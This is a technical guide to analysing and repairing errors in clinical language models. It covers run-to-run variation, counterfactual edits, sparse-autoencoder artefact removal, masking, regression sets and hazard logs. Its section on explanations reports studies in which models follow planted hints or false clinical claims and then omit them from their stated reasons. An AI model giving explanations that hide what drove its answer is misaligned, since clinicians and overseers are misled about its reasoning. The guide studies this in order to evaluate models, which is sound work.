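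A baseline input is also harder to choose than for BERT. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary generative models never learn a token that stands for missing information, so zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to them. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-text token instead. The planted-cue tests by Bastings and colleagues did not include a generative model, so they don't show how well that baseline works.

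*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the actual effects of removing tokens in versions of two open models, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The two measures agreed less when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens have attributions near zero and noise determines their order. This is another reason to read only the top of the list.

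### Stable and unstable errors

Before removing anything, the analyst needs to know how much the answers vary on unchanged text. Suppose a team runs a prompted model ten times on each of 200 metastasis orders:

| Number of orders | Wrong answers in ten runs, per order | Expected errors in one run |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 |
| **200** | | **29** |

A second run would also produce about 29 errors, but only about 23 would be on the same orders as in the first run: the 20 stable errors and 30 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 of the unstable ones. The stable errors are better to read first because something in the text or the prompt reliably produces them. An order that is misclassified in all ten runs could still have a true error rate as low as about 74%.

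Taking the majority answer of three runs lowers the chance of an error on an unstable order from 30% to 3 × 0.3² − 2 × 0.3³ = 21.6%. It doesn't correct the 20 stable errors, and it makes errors more likely on any order the model gets wrong more than half the time.

Unstable errors can still be systematic. If the word "fall" raises the chance of a wrong answer from 5% to 30% in every order that contains it, few of the errors will recur on every run, but they share a cause. The team should therefore compare error rates across all runs for orders with and without the cue.

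Overall accuracy doesn't show how a generative model's errors vary between runs. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in Radiation Oncology* (2025), GPT-5 scored between 92.3% and 93.0% in five runs of a 293-question examination, a range of about two questions. These scores don't show whether it missed the same questions each time.

Random variation also makes a single before-and-after comparison almost useless. If a model is wrong in 30% of runs, then for 42% of pairs of runs on identical text (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), one will be right and the other wrong. The team therefore has to run each version repeatedly. If the model chooses the head injury protocol in 3 of 20 runs without the fall and 14 of 20 with it, chance is an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.001, Fisher's exact test). That result applies to only one order, so the team needs to test many orders to show a pattern.

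Each run should start in a new session. *Same Facts, Different Updates* studies how models allocate medical resources when a scenario gains one extra sentence, and reports that their behaviour depends on whether the model sees its earlier answer or starts afresh.

### Removing passages when only text comes back

An analyst without access to gradients can delete or replace one passage at a time and count how often the answer changes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that the analyst has to repeat these removals for every example. At ten runs per sentence, a 40-sentence note would take 400 runs. Removing whole sections first, then individual sentences only within the sections whose removal changes the answer, takes fewer runs.

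*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The models gave up to five reasons for each answer, each with an exact quotation from the question. The team then replaced one quoted passage at a time with "REDACTED" and ran the model again. Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer.

This is weaker evidence against the stated reasons than it seems. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and removing one passage at a time misses redundant clues, just as removing one word at a time does. The team also compared each redacted run with a single baseline answer, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the 10%.

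Redaction lowered accuracy by one to five percentage points for all three models, although Afolabi and colleagues also write that it helped more often than it harmed. They compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. For GPT-5, their figures imply roughly 33% and 5%. GPT-5 started with 92 right answers and only eight wrong ones, so it lost more right answers than it gained.

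### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

A generative model can explain its answer, but it produces the explanation as it produces any other text, by predicting likely tokens, so the stated reasons may not match the computation behind the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that explanations can leave out a cue that changed the answer.

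Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example inspired by that work. They asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

To measure such gaps, Matton and colleagues change one piece of information in a question at a time, sample many answers, and calculate how far the distribution of answers shifts. They then correlate these shifts with how often the explanations mention each piece of information. A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations mention the most influential information most often. On 30 medical exam questions, the correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77) and lower for the newer GPT-4o and Claude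 3.5 Sonnet.

Planted hints give a more direct test. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as correct, GPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint in 51% of cases, while GPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did. The team searched for acknowledgements with a fixed set of text patterns, which may have missed subtle ones.

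In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran a much larger test with 8,627 questions. They added either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the visible response mentioned the added sentence.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after a false claim | After a bare assertion | Response omitted the claim | Response omitted the assertion |
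|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion changed more answers, and the responses mentioned it less often. Among GPT-5.4's responses that didn't mention the assertion, 61% gave the wrong option it named, although a model can also leave out an assertion that it ignored. The assertion raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority, but by only 4 when it came from the patient.

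The written reasoning that some models produce before they answer is more informative. The two open models left the added sentence out of only 2% to 19% of these reasoning traces. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, check for signs of outside influence. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of the affected decisions from gpt-oss-120b's traces at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best result from visible responses was 32%. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the team wrote the guidance after studying the same data. Vendors of the leading models also withhold the full traces.

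A trace can carry a cue's influence without mentioning the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad truncated 40 such traces from the smallest model at various points, pasted each beginning after the same question without the cue, and had the model complete each one 30 times. The wrong answer typically reached a 50% probability about a third of the way through the trace when the cue was the false claim, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it was the bare assertion.

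Error analysts should therefore treat a model's explanation as a source of hypotheses. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found a clear systematic error. In 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack, OpenAI's consumer health tool recommended a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. They write that the explanations "revealed the failure mechanism", because these mentioned a warning sign in the blood gases and then dismissed it, for instance because the patient could still speak in full sentences. This account is plausible but untested, and removing the detail about speech and rerunning the cases would show whether that detail matters.

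### Tone, formatting and gender in patient messages

Several studies have used counterfactual edits to test the advice that generative models give patients. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited just over 200 patient messages in nine ways, such as swapping the patient's gender, adding typing errors or extra spaces, and making the tone anxious or "colorful". GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each message three times. The researchers compared the answers on three decisions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they should be given a test or other resource.

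The edits changed the advice on managing at home in 5.4% (capital letters) to 12.9% (colourful tone) of cases, net of the rate at which the advice changed when the original message was rerun. Colourful tone also raised the rate of wrongly advising patients to stay at home by 5.9 percentage points. When the messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

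The rerun controls for random variation, but it doesn't show what a neutral edit would do. Adding extra spaces is a nearly neutral edit, and it changed the home-care advice in 6.4% of cases, compared with 7.8% for swapping the gender. Much of the apparent effect of gender may therefore be general instability. Gourabathina and colleagues describe their results as evidence of brittleness, not of consistent effects of particular edits.

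*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares models' decisions with those of 36 medical students. It concludes that gender and tone affect models more than humans, based on the mutual information between decisions before and after an edit. This measure is low whenever nearly all the answers are the same. A model that always advised against managing at home would score zero, even though no edit would change its advice. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home, which partly explains their low scores.

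A later study with physicians avoids this problem by measuring accuracy. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested five models on edits of gender and tone and took the majority view of three physicians on the original case as the correct answer. GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate on the original cases and the physicians 90.5%, but a colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points. An edit might have changed the medical facts, so the team repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same:

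| Rater | Average change in accuracy after the edits (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians were stable partly because the team selected cases on which the physicians had not changed their minds. Comparing the models with each other is therefore more useful than comparing them with the physicians. MedGemma was the least accurate model on the original cases but the most stable, so a hospital can't infer a model's stability from its accuracy.

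The direction of the effect also differed between studies. Edits tended to reduce care in the first study but increased unnecessary care in the latest. The studies used different models, labels and questions, and the first let the models answer freely before coding their advice. So a hospital should not assume that a known cue will shift its own model's answers in the same direction.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a newer system, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 cases in 16 versions each. They found no significant effect of race or sex, but the data were compatible with dangerous under-triage being anywhere from 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common in Black patients than in white patients. In borderline cases, reassurance from relatives or friends raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, though most of the changed recommendations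 were still medically acceptable.

The most striking finding came from adding normal test results to the case of a patient who had thought about taking an overdose. A message offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses without the results and in none with them. Normal blood tests don't make such a patient safer, so they acted as a spurious cue with a stable and serious effect.

### Altered answers in medical examinations

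In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the patient the same and replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 questions. All six models did worse after the change. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini's from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%.

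Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign of pattern matching. The models may instead avoid "None of the other answers" because it is rarely correct in the exams in their training data. That would also be a shortcut, but a narrower one that might not affect tasks without that option. Adding the phrase as a wrong option to other questions would help separate the two explanations. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason before answering, had the smallest drops, so the results for the other four may not apply to newer reasoning models.

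### Turning free text into countable errors

When a model writes advice or a summary, the team has to define an error before it can count any. For advice, it can code each response into a fixed set of outcomes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* does this for answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, with 150 responses per model:

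| Outcome | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or acceptable urgency | 133 | 123 | 113 |
| Too little urgency | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| Too much urgency | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| No explicit recommendation | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The last category matters because a forced choice would hide vague answers. Once every response has a code, the team can compare errors with correct responses, look for shared wording and test suspected cues as before.

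A summary contains many statements, so the team needs a checklist. Clinicians list the facts a summary must include, such as allergies and current drugs, and mark each one as present, missing or wrong. They also mark statements that the original note doesn't support. A missing fact counts as a false negative and an unsupported statement as a false positive.

Suppose 100 notes record a drug allergy and the model's summaries omit it for 12 of them. The allergy appears outside the allergy section in 10 of those 12 notes, compared with 15 of the other 88. The odds ratio is (10 ÷ 2) ÷ (15 ÷ 73), or about 24. The team can move the allergy to the allergy section and run the model again to test whether its position causes the omission.

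Attributions are harder to use here because an omitted fact has no output tokens to explain. If the model's weights are open, the analyst can insert the missing sentence into the summary and measure how that sentence's log-probability changes with the wording of the note.

Coding the replies can introduce errors. In *The Medium is the Message*, Llama-3-8B converted the models' free-text advice into yes-or-no decisions. If a colourful message leads to a chattier reply, and the coding model misclassifies chatty replies, the advice will seem to have changed even if only its style has. To check for this, people should code a random sample without knowing which version of the message produced each reply. Linzmayer and Elhadad made a similar check on 100 questions, and their human reader agreed with the judging model almost perfectly (kappa 0.94).

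The method stops working when experts can't agree on what the text should contain. A checklist can cover allergies, but not whether a summary gives the right emphasis to a patient's worsening breathlessness. In the MedPerturb study, medical students recommended managing at home over 30% more often after reading a summary written by GPT-4 than after reading the original case. The summaries came from simulated conversations, so missing facts may explain part of the shift, but tone and emphasis may also have contributed. To detect such effects, the team can compare clinicians' decisions from the summary with their decisions from the full note. This comparison shows whether a summary changed a decision, but often not which sentence changed it.

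## Repairing the model and testing it again

Once counterfactual edits have confirmed a cause, the team can choose a remedy that fits it. If the labels follow a bad rule, for example, the team can correct them, since more training on the same data won't help. When the model never receives the patient's age, the remedy is to add it to the input, because better labels can't supply it.

| Confirmed cause | Remedy | Possible example |
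|---|---|---|
| Labels are wrong or follow a bad rule | Correct the labels or rewrite the rule | Swedish reports that assessors could not downgrade from "serious" |
| The training data lack a kind of case | Add such cases | "Routine brain" orders at Stanford |
| A heading or template acts as a cue | Remove or mask it | "First reaction after medication" |
| An ordinary word acts as a cue | Train on edited text | "Fall" in metastasis orders |
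| The model lacks an input | Supply it | Age in MRI orders |
| No repair works well enough | Send the cases to a person or narrow the intended use | Side-effect reports from consumers |

### Correcting labels and adding what is missing

Correcting labels is often the repair that takes the least work, because experts have already reread many of the cases, and it improves the test data as well as the training data. But if the rule behind the wrong labels stays in force, next year's reports will contain the same errors. The Swedish agency cannot rewrite a European guideline on its own, but it could store a second label for the model, based only on what the text describes. Experts should also reread a sample of the training labels that the model agreed with, as with the test labels.

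Adding new cases helps when the training data has too few of a kind. In *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea used a BERT model to identify the underlying cause of death on US death certificates. Accuracy was below 90% for every broad group of causes that made up less than 1% of the data, such as congenital conditions (71%) and pregnancy and childbirth (58%). Copying the few existing cases, as the Stanford team did to balance its protocols, adds no new wording. If all the new cases come from one clinic, the model may learn to recognise that clinic's template instead of the condition.

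Adding a missing input gives the model information that retraining on the text alone could not, but the model may ignore it or use it badly. Van Aken and colleagues found one model whose predicted risk of death hardly changed with age. After adding an age field, the team should edit the age and check that predictions change as clinicians expect. The field must also be available when the model runs. A diagnosis code that staff enter after the scan would raise test scores but be empty once the model is deployed.

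### Removing cues and training on edited text

Deleting a heading is simple and easy to check. The hospital has to delete it from both the training data and every new note, because a model trained with headings may respond oddly without them. Some headings, such as "Family History", also change the meaning of the text below them, so replacing each heading with a neutral marker for its section is safer than leaving a blank. Deleting headings doesn't remove any other features that identify the form, such as a consumer's writing style.

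Training on edited text suits ordinary words that the model still needs. Suppose 100 training orders mention a fall and 90 of them have the head injury label. The team inserts "one fall last year" into 80 orders for other protocols and keeps their labels. "Fall" now occurs with the head injury label in 90 of 180 orders, so it predicts that label much less reliably. However, the model may also learn to disregard a fall this morning, which is a good reason to suspect a head injury. The team can reduce this risk by including edits in which a recent fall changes the correct label.

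### CAST: subtracting artefacts inside the model

Teams can delete only the cues they can find in the text. CAST, the method Mu and Chen used to predict death within 30 days of discharge, removes artefacts from the model's internal activity instead.

After each layer, ClinicalBERT holds a list of 768 numbers for every token. One number usually takes part in many unrelated patterns, so it means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that describes the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features:

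internal state ≈ constant + sum over features of (activation of feature × direction of feature)

A feature's direction is a list of 768 numbers that stays the same for every token, and its activation is the amount of that feature in the current token. Mu and Chen's dictionary has 8,192 features, and the "TopK" version keeps only the 64 with the highest activations for each token. They trained it on 200,000 hospital notes until the sums came close to the original states. The limit of 64 is meant to make each feature stand for one recognisable thing, such as walking unaided or a line break in a list.

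CAST then works in three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly. It describes the feature, assigns it to a category and decides whether it relates to mortality.
2. Mu and Chen repeat this three times. They suppress a feature only if all three runs call it a formatting or de-identification artefact that has nothing to do with mortality. About half of the features that at least one run called an artefact pass this test.
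3. During fine-tuning, they freeze the layers up to the chosen one, subtract the artefacts from its output and train the layers above:

new state = old state − sum over artefact features of (activation × direction)

For example, suppose the autoencoder represents a token as 2.0 × "walks unaided" plus 0.8 × "line break", plus a remainder that it doesn't capture. CAST subtracts 0.8 × "line break" and leaves the rest, including the remainder, unchanged.

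The suppressed features include line breaks, tick boxes and the placeholders that replace names and dates in research data. Suppressing the placeholders makes particular sense because notes in a working hospital contain real names and dates, so a model that relied on placeholders would lose that cue once deployed.

The results for ClinicalBERT, with the autoencoder at layer 11 of 12, were as follows:

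| Training method | F1, threshold 0.5 | F1, tuned threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.260 | 0.294 | 0.832 |
| Artefacts deleted from the text | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.855 |
| CAST, TopK version | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.858 |

Most of the rise in F1 from 0.260 to 0.296 disappears when each model uses the threshold that worked best on separate validation data. The remaining difference of 0.006 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). A hospital could therefore have got nearly the same F1 by changing the ordinary model's threshold. The gain in AUROC is more convincing (p = 0.0002), but simply deleting the artefacts from the text produced most of it.

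Deletion was less dependable in other set-ups. In the layer 8 comparison, it lowered ClinicalBERT's F1 from 0.255 to 0.224. In the same comparison, it raised the F1 of Clinical-Longformer, which reads longer passages, from 0.203 to 0.304 but lowered its AUROC from 0.856 to 0.837. Every figure comes from a single random seed, so the p-values account for chance in the choice of test patients but not in training.

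Mu and Chen also ran the trained models on 42,548 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same hospital. The TopK version no longer had an advantage in F1 (0.293, against 0.297 for ordinary fine-tuning), but its AUROC was still higher (0.842, against 0.826). They write that the gains in F1 carried over cleanly, but they compare ordinary fine-tuning with whichever of three CAST versions did best on MIMIC-III in each set-up. The database was also not entirely new to the method, because 120,000 of the 200,000 notes used to train the autoencoders came from MIMIC-III.

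No clinician checked the features' labels, and some look doubtful. Mu and Chen list one feature as a worsening of chronic lung disease, but their example of the text that activates it is "temp > 101.5, worsening pain", which reads like standard advice on when to call the doctor. If so, CAST kept a feature for template text as if it were clinical evidence. Another feature responds to a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds. These are reassuring findings, yet the feature pushed predictions towards death more strongly than any other they list. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, clinicians did review the features' interpretations.

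Mu and Chen acknowledge that their study lacked clinical review and covered one task at one institution. They also warn that artefacts may be related to patients' demographic characteristics, so suppressing the artefacts could affect some groups more than others.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

A feature with a plausible description may not correspond to anything the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with ones that had important parts fixed at random values. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard test of how well features can be described, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and did equally well when used to edit a model's knowledge. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

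They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of them. TopK, the type behind CAST's best ClinicalBERT results, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, so a template used by one small clinic may not get its own feature, and CAST would then have nothing to subtract.

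The features an autoencoder finds can also depend on its random seed. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained autoencoders on a model of coded health records, and only 21% of features reappeared with a different seed. Results may differ for clinical notes, but a team that uses CAST should retrain the autoencoder with a different seed and check whether the same artefacts appear.

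*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, classes a feature description as weakly supported if it rests only on selected passages that activate the feature. CAST labels its features this way. A description would be better supported if it predicted which unseen passages activate the feature and which similar ones do not. CAST does follow one of the review's recommendations by leaving the unexplained remainder in place, which keeps errors in the autoencoder's description from distorting the result.

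Mu and Chen's strongest evidence is the contrast between blocking artefact features and blocking mortality features, but they do not report blocking an equal number of randomly chosen features. That comparison would show whether the improvement depended on blocking artefact features or whether blocking almost any unimportant features would have helped.

Methods simpler than sparse autoencoders may find the same cues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. An autoencoder feature for punctuation led them to discover that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Ordinary logistic regression on the model's internal states also pointed to this flaw in the dataset. They also had a language model rank features by relevance and removed the lowest-ranked ones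 from three classifiers. On altered test data, AUROC rose by 0.024 and 0.052 for two classifiers and apparently fell by 0.077 for the third, though the paper's wording on that result is contradictory.

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) adds that findings from clinical autoencoders mostly come from particular models or specialties and do not readily carry over to others. A hospital that already knows its templates should probably delete them from the text first. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows which artefacts to look for, because it can suggest possible artefacts to test by editing the text.

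### Masking and adversarial training

In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) repaired a classifier that labels research articles by type, such as "case report" or "randomised controlled trial". The type depends on how a study was done, but the classifier also relied on the study's topic.

To measure this, the team replaced every recognised disease, drug, body part and similar term in the test articles with a different one of the same kind, and added noise, for example by deleting words. The correct labels stayed the same, but F1 fell from 0.668 to 0.573, and the model missed a quarter of the labels it had previously got right.

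They tried two repairs. Masking replaces the topical terms in half of the training articles with markers such as "[DISORDER]", so the model can't rely on the specific disease. Adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts the article's topic from the main model's internal state. Training then adjusts the main model to make the second classifier less accurate, which should remove information about the topic.

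| Training | F1, original text | F1, altered text | Correct labels lost after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% |

Masking accounts for nearly all the improvement on altered text. Adversarial training added little there, though it slightly improved results on the original text. The test favours masking, because the team masked the same categories of terms that it later replaced in the test articles, and found them with the same software. Articles from a medical field absent from the training data would have been a harder and more realistic test.

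The repair corrected both false negatives and false positives. The original model missed a randomised trial of anaesthetics for cataract surgery, giving it a score of 0.452. After adversarial training, the words "prospective" and "randomized" had more influence and the score rose to 0.696. The original model also labelled an article about kidney transplants a follow-up study because it mentioned "outpatient follow-up". Masking and adversarial training together lowered that score from 0.571 to 0.482. Corrections were more common when the article named its type explicitly.

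The combined repair also caused a new error. The original model had correctly identified a randomised trial in pigs as a veterinary trial, with a score of 0.559. After the repair, the score was 0.495, just too low for that label. A plausible explanation is that the training taught the model to disregard animals as a topic, even though they are part of the definition of a veterinary trial. Ming and colleagues likewise note that "a 45-year-old man" is good evidence for a case report. Some of the changes after retraining are small enough that a different random seed might have produced them.

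When the team masked the terms in all the training articles instead of half, F1 fell to 0.661 on the original text and 0.591 on the altered text. Masking diseases in imaging orders would be a mistake in any case, because the suspected disease largely determines the protocol. A hospital could instead mask the names of doctors, wards and forms.

### Sending cases to a person

If no repair works well enough, the hospital can have staff handle the affected cases. Usually, a person reads every case to which the model gives a low confidence score. This works only if the model's errors tend to have low scores. Popescu and colleagues tried to improve their model's scores with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number learned from held-out data. The average gap between score and accuracy fell from 1.40 to 1.13 percentage points, but the largest gap in any band of scores grew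 from 31 to 42 points. High scores became more reliable, but low and medium scores became less reliable.

Popescu and colleagues consider the high scores the most important in practice. But lower scores matter more for deciding which cases to pass to a person, because the threshold will usually lie among them. The team should set the threshold by counting errors among cases with similar scores.

Systematic errors can also have high scores. The death certificate model gave a score of 1 to its predictions for deaths from ear disease and got them all wrong. This is a tiny example, since only six certificates in the data had such a cause. No score threshold would have caught these errors, but a rule based on the trigger would have, such as sending every certificate that mentions an ear disease to a person.

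Such a rule takes staff time. If a hospital receives 3,000 orders a month and 300 mention a fall, a radiologist has to read all 300, even if the model would have misclassified only 30. The rule will also miss an order that says "slipped on ice". The radiologist should choose a protocol before seeing the model's suggestion.

Narrowing the intended use goes further, because the model then never receives the excluded cases. The Swedish agency could restrict its classifier to reports from health workers, since each report records who sent it. The restriction has to depend on something known before the model runs, so Stanford could not safely limit its model to orders that don't need the "routine brain" protocol. Nobody knows which orders those are until a radiologist has chosen the protocol. Software should enforce the limit, because busy staff may otherwise start using the model outside it.

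### Testing on fresh data

The team can't tell whether a repair works by testing it on the errors that led to it, because the old model got all of them wrong and almost any change will appear to help. Courtman and colleagues' five versions of one classifier had few errors in common, so retraining any one of them without a repair would have corrected many of its errors and introduced others. The team should compare the repaired model with a control retrained in the same way but without the repair.

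Testing many repairs on the same cases and keeping the best one tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose a team tries 20 repairs, none of which has any effect, and tests each on the same 500 cases. Every version has a true accuracy of 90%, but each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 92.5% on average. Real versions share many errors, so the overstatement is usually smaller, but it grows as the team tries more repairs.

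Kantamneni and colleagues chose among methods on validation data and used the test data only to report the result. They point out that choosing the best of many autoencoders by test score could have made the technique look better than the other methods when it wasn't. A hospital can follow the same rule by setting aside several batches of recent cases before it starts work on the model. If the repaired model fails on one batch and the team changes the model again, that batch becomes development data and the next test needs a new batch.

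The fresh data must include enough cases with the trigger. If the repaired model makes no errors on 30 such cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 cases without an error.

### Keeping the old failures as a regression set

The team can still use the examined errors as a regression set, a fixed collection of cases it reruns after every change to check whether old faults have returned. The set should include cases with the trigger that the old model classified correctly, because a repair can break those, as it did with the pig trial. It should also include pairs of original and edited texts, with the expected answer for each. For a generative model, the team needs to run each case several times and record how often the answer is wrong.

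Before each change, the team should decide what counts as a failure, such as any wrong answer that could seriously harm a patient. A failed case is a reason to stop and investigate. Passing every case is only weak evidence that the repair worked, because the developers know these cases and may have fitted the repair to them. The team should therefore report this result separately from accuracy on fresh data.

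### Checking subgroups for new harm

A repair can move errors from one group of patients to another. Suppose a team trains its classifier on edited orders to stop "fall" from hiding metastases, then tests it on 2,000 fresh orders:

| Orders | Number | Errors by the control | Errors after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metastasis, fall mentioned | 60 | 38 | 15 |
| Metastasis, no fall mentioned | 240 | 60 | 58 |
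| Head injury, fall mentioned | 200 | 8 | 24 |
| All others | 1,500 | 105 | 104 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **211** | **201** |

Although overall accuracy rises only from 89.5% to 90.0%, the number of errors changes greatly in two groups. The repaired model misses 23 fewer metastasis orders that mention a fall, but it misclassifies three times as many head injuries as before. If those head injury patients might have a fresh bleed, the repaired model could be more dangerous than the old one.

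The team should choose the groups before the test. One group should be patients with the trigger whose correct class is the one the cue suggests, since an overcorrection is most likely to harm them. The team should also group cases by age, sex, ward and type of form, and count the two kinds of error separately in each group. Small groups will give uncertain results, so the team may need to collect extra cases for them.

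In this example, the team could try again with edits that distinguish an old fall from a recent one, then test the new version on the next batch. It could also keep the repaired model and send every order that mentions a fall to a radiologist. The safety reviewers would then have to decide whether the hospital can accept the errors that remain.

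## Taking the findings into a safety review

In a safety review, clinicians, managers and engineers decide whether a hospital can accept the errors that remain after a repair. They need to know how each failure mode could harm patients, which an odds ratio or a list of words does not show. The analyst therefore enters every failure mode in the hazard log, the review's record of possible harms.

### Writing an entry

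Error analysis supplies the trigger, the wrong output and the error rate for the entry. The remaining fields cover what people do after a wrong output, whether anyone would notice it and who could be harmed. These depend on how people work with the model, so an analyst can't fill them in without help from the staff who will use it.

Suppose a medicines agency uses a classifier to decide which side-effect reports its assessors read first. Its recall for serious reports is 0.70 when a health worker wrote the report and 0.50 when a consumer did, a gap like the one in the Swedish study. The agency receives 12,000 consumer reports a year, 30% of them serious.

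missed serious reports = reports × share that are serious × (1 − recall)

With a recall of 0.70, the model would miss 12,000 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 1,080 serious consumer reports a year. With a recall of 0.50, it misses 1,800. The lower recall therefore delays 720 more serious reports a year, or about 14 a week.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A consumer wrote the report, and the reaction was serious |
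| Wrong output | "Non-serious" |
| What staff do next | They leave the report in the ordinary queue, where it may wait for weeks |
| Harm | The agency recognises a dangerous side effect late, and other patients keep taking the drug |
| Severity | Catastrophic, because several patients could die |
| Frequency | 1,800 delayed reports a year, 720 of them due to the gap; about a 16% chance a year that a delay leads to deaths |
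| Chance of detection | Poor, because nothing prompts anyone to reread the report before its turn |
| Control | Within two working days, an assessor skims every consumer report that the model calls non-serious |
| Remaining risk | About 180 delayed reports a year, if assessors recognise 90% of those the model missed; under a 2% chance a year of deaths |
| Owner | Head of the assessment team |

The log should include both the 1,800 delays and the 720 that closing the gap would prevent, because patients are exposed to the consequences of all 1,800. Most delays do no harm, so neither figure is a count of injured patients. The 16% assumes that one delayed report in 10,000 leads to a warning so late that people die, which gives 0.18 such events a year. Nobody has measured that rate, and it affects the result as much as the recall does, so the log should record who estimated it and how.

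The control also takes a lot of assessors' time. If three-quarters of the consumer reports that the model flags are in fact serious, it flags 2,400 and leaves 9,600 for assessors to skim, about 38 per working day. The model then only changes the order in which assessors read consumer reports, and the reviewers could reasonably ask whether the agency needs it for those reports.

### Ranking a rare harm above a frequent one

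A risk matrix combines likelihood and severity into one rating. This one is from the *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers a set of British rules for exchanging health records:

| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Significant** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Considerable** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Major** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
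| **Catastrophic** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The agency's model also raises 600 false alarms a year on consumer reports. These are certain to happen, but each takes an assessor only a few minutes, so they are rated 3 (very high likelihood, minor harm). A fatal late warning is unlikely in any one year but is rated 4 (low likelihood, catastrophic harm). A rating of 4 means the agency must eliminate or reduce the risk, so it should deal with the late warnings before the false alarms.

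With the control in place, the likelihood falls to very low and the rating to 3. Under the log's definitions, a 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. A catastrophic harm is rated at least 3 however rare it is, so the owner would have to justify the remaining risk in writing.

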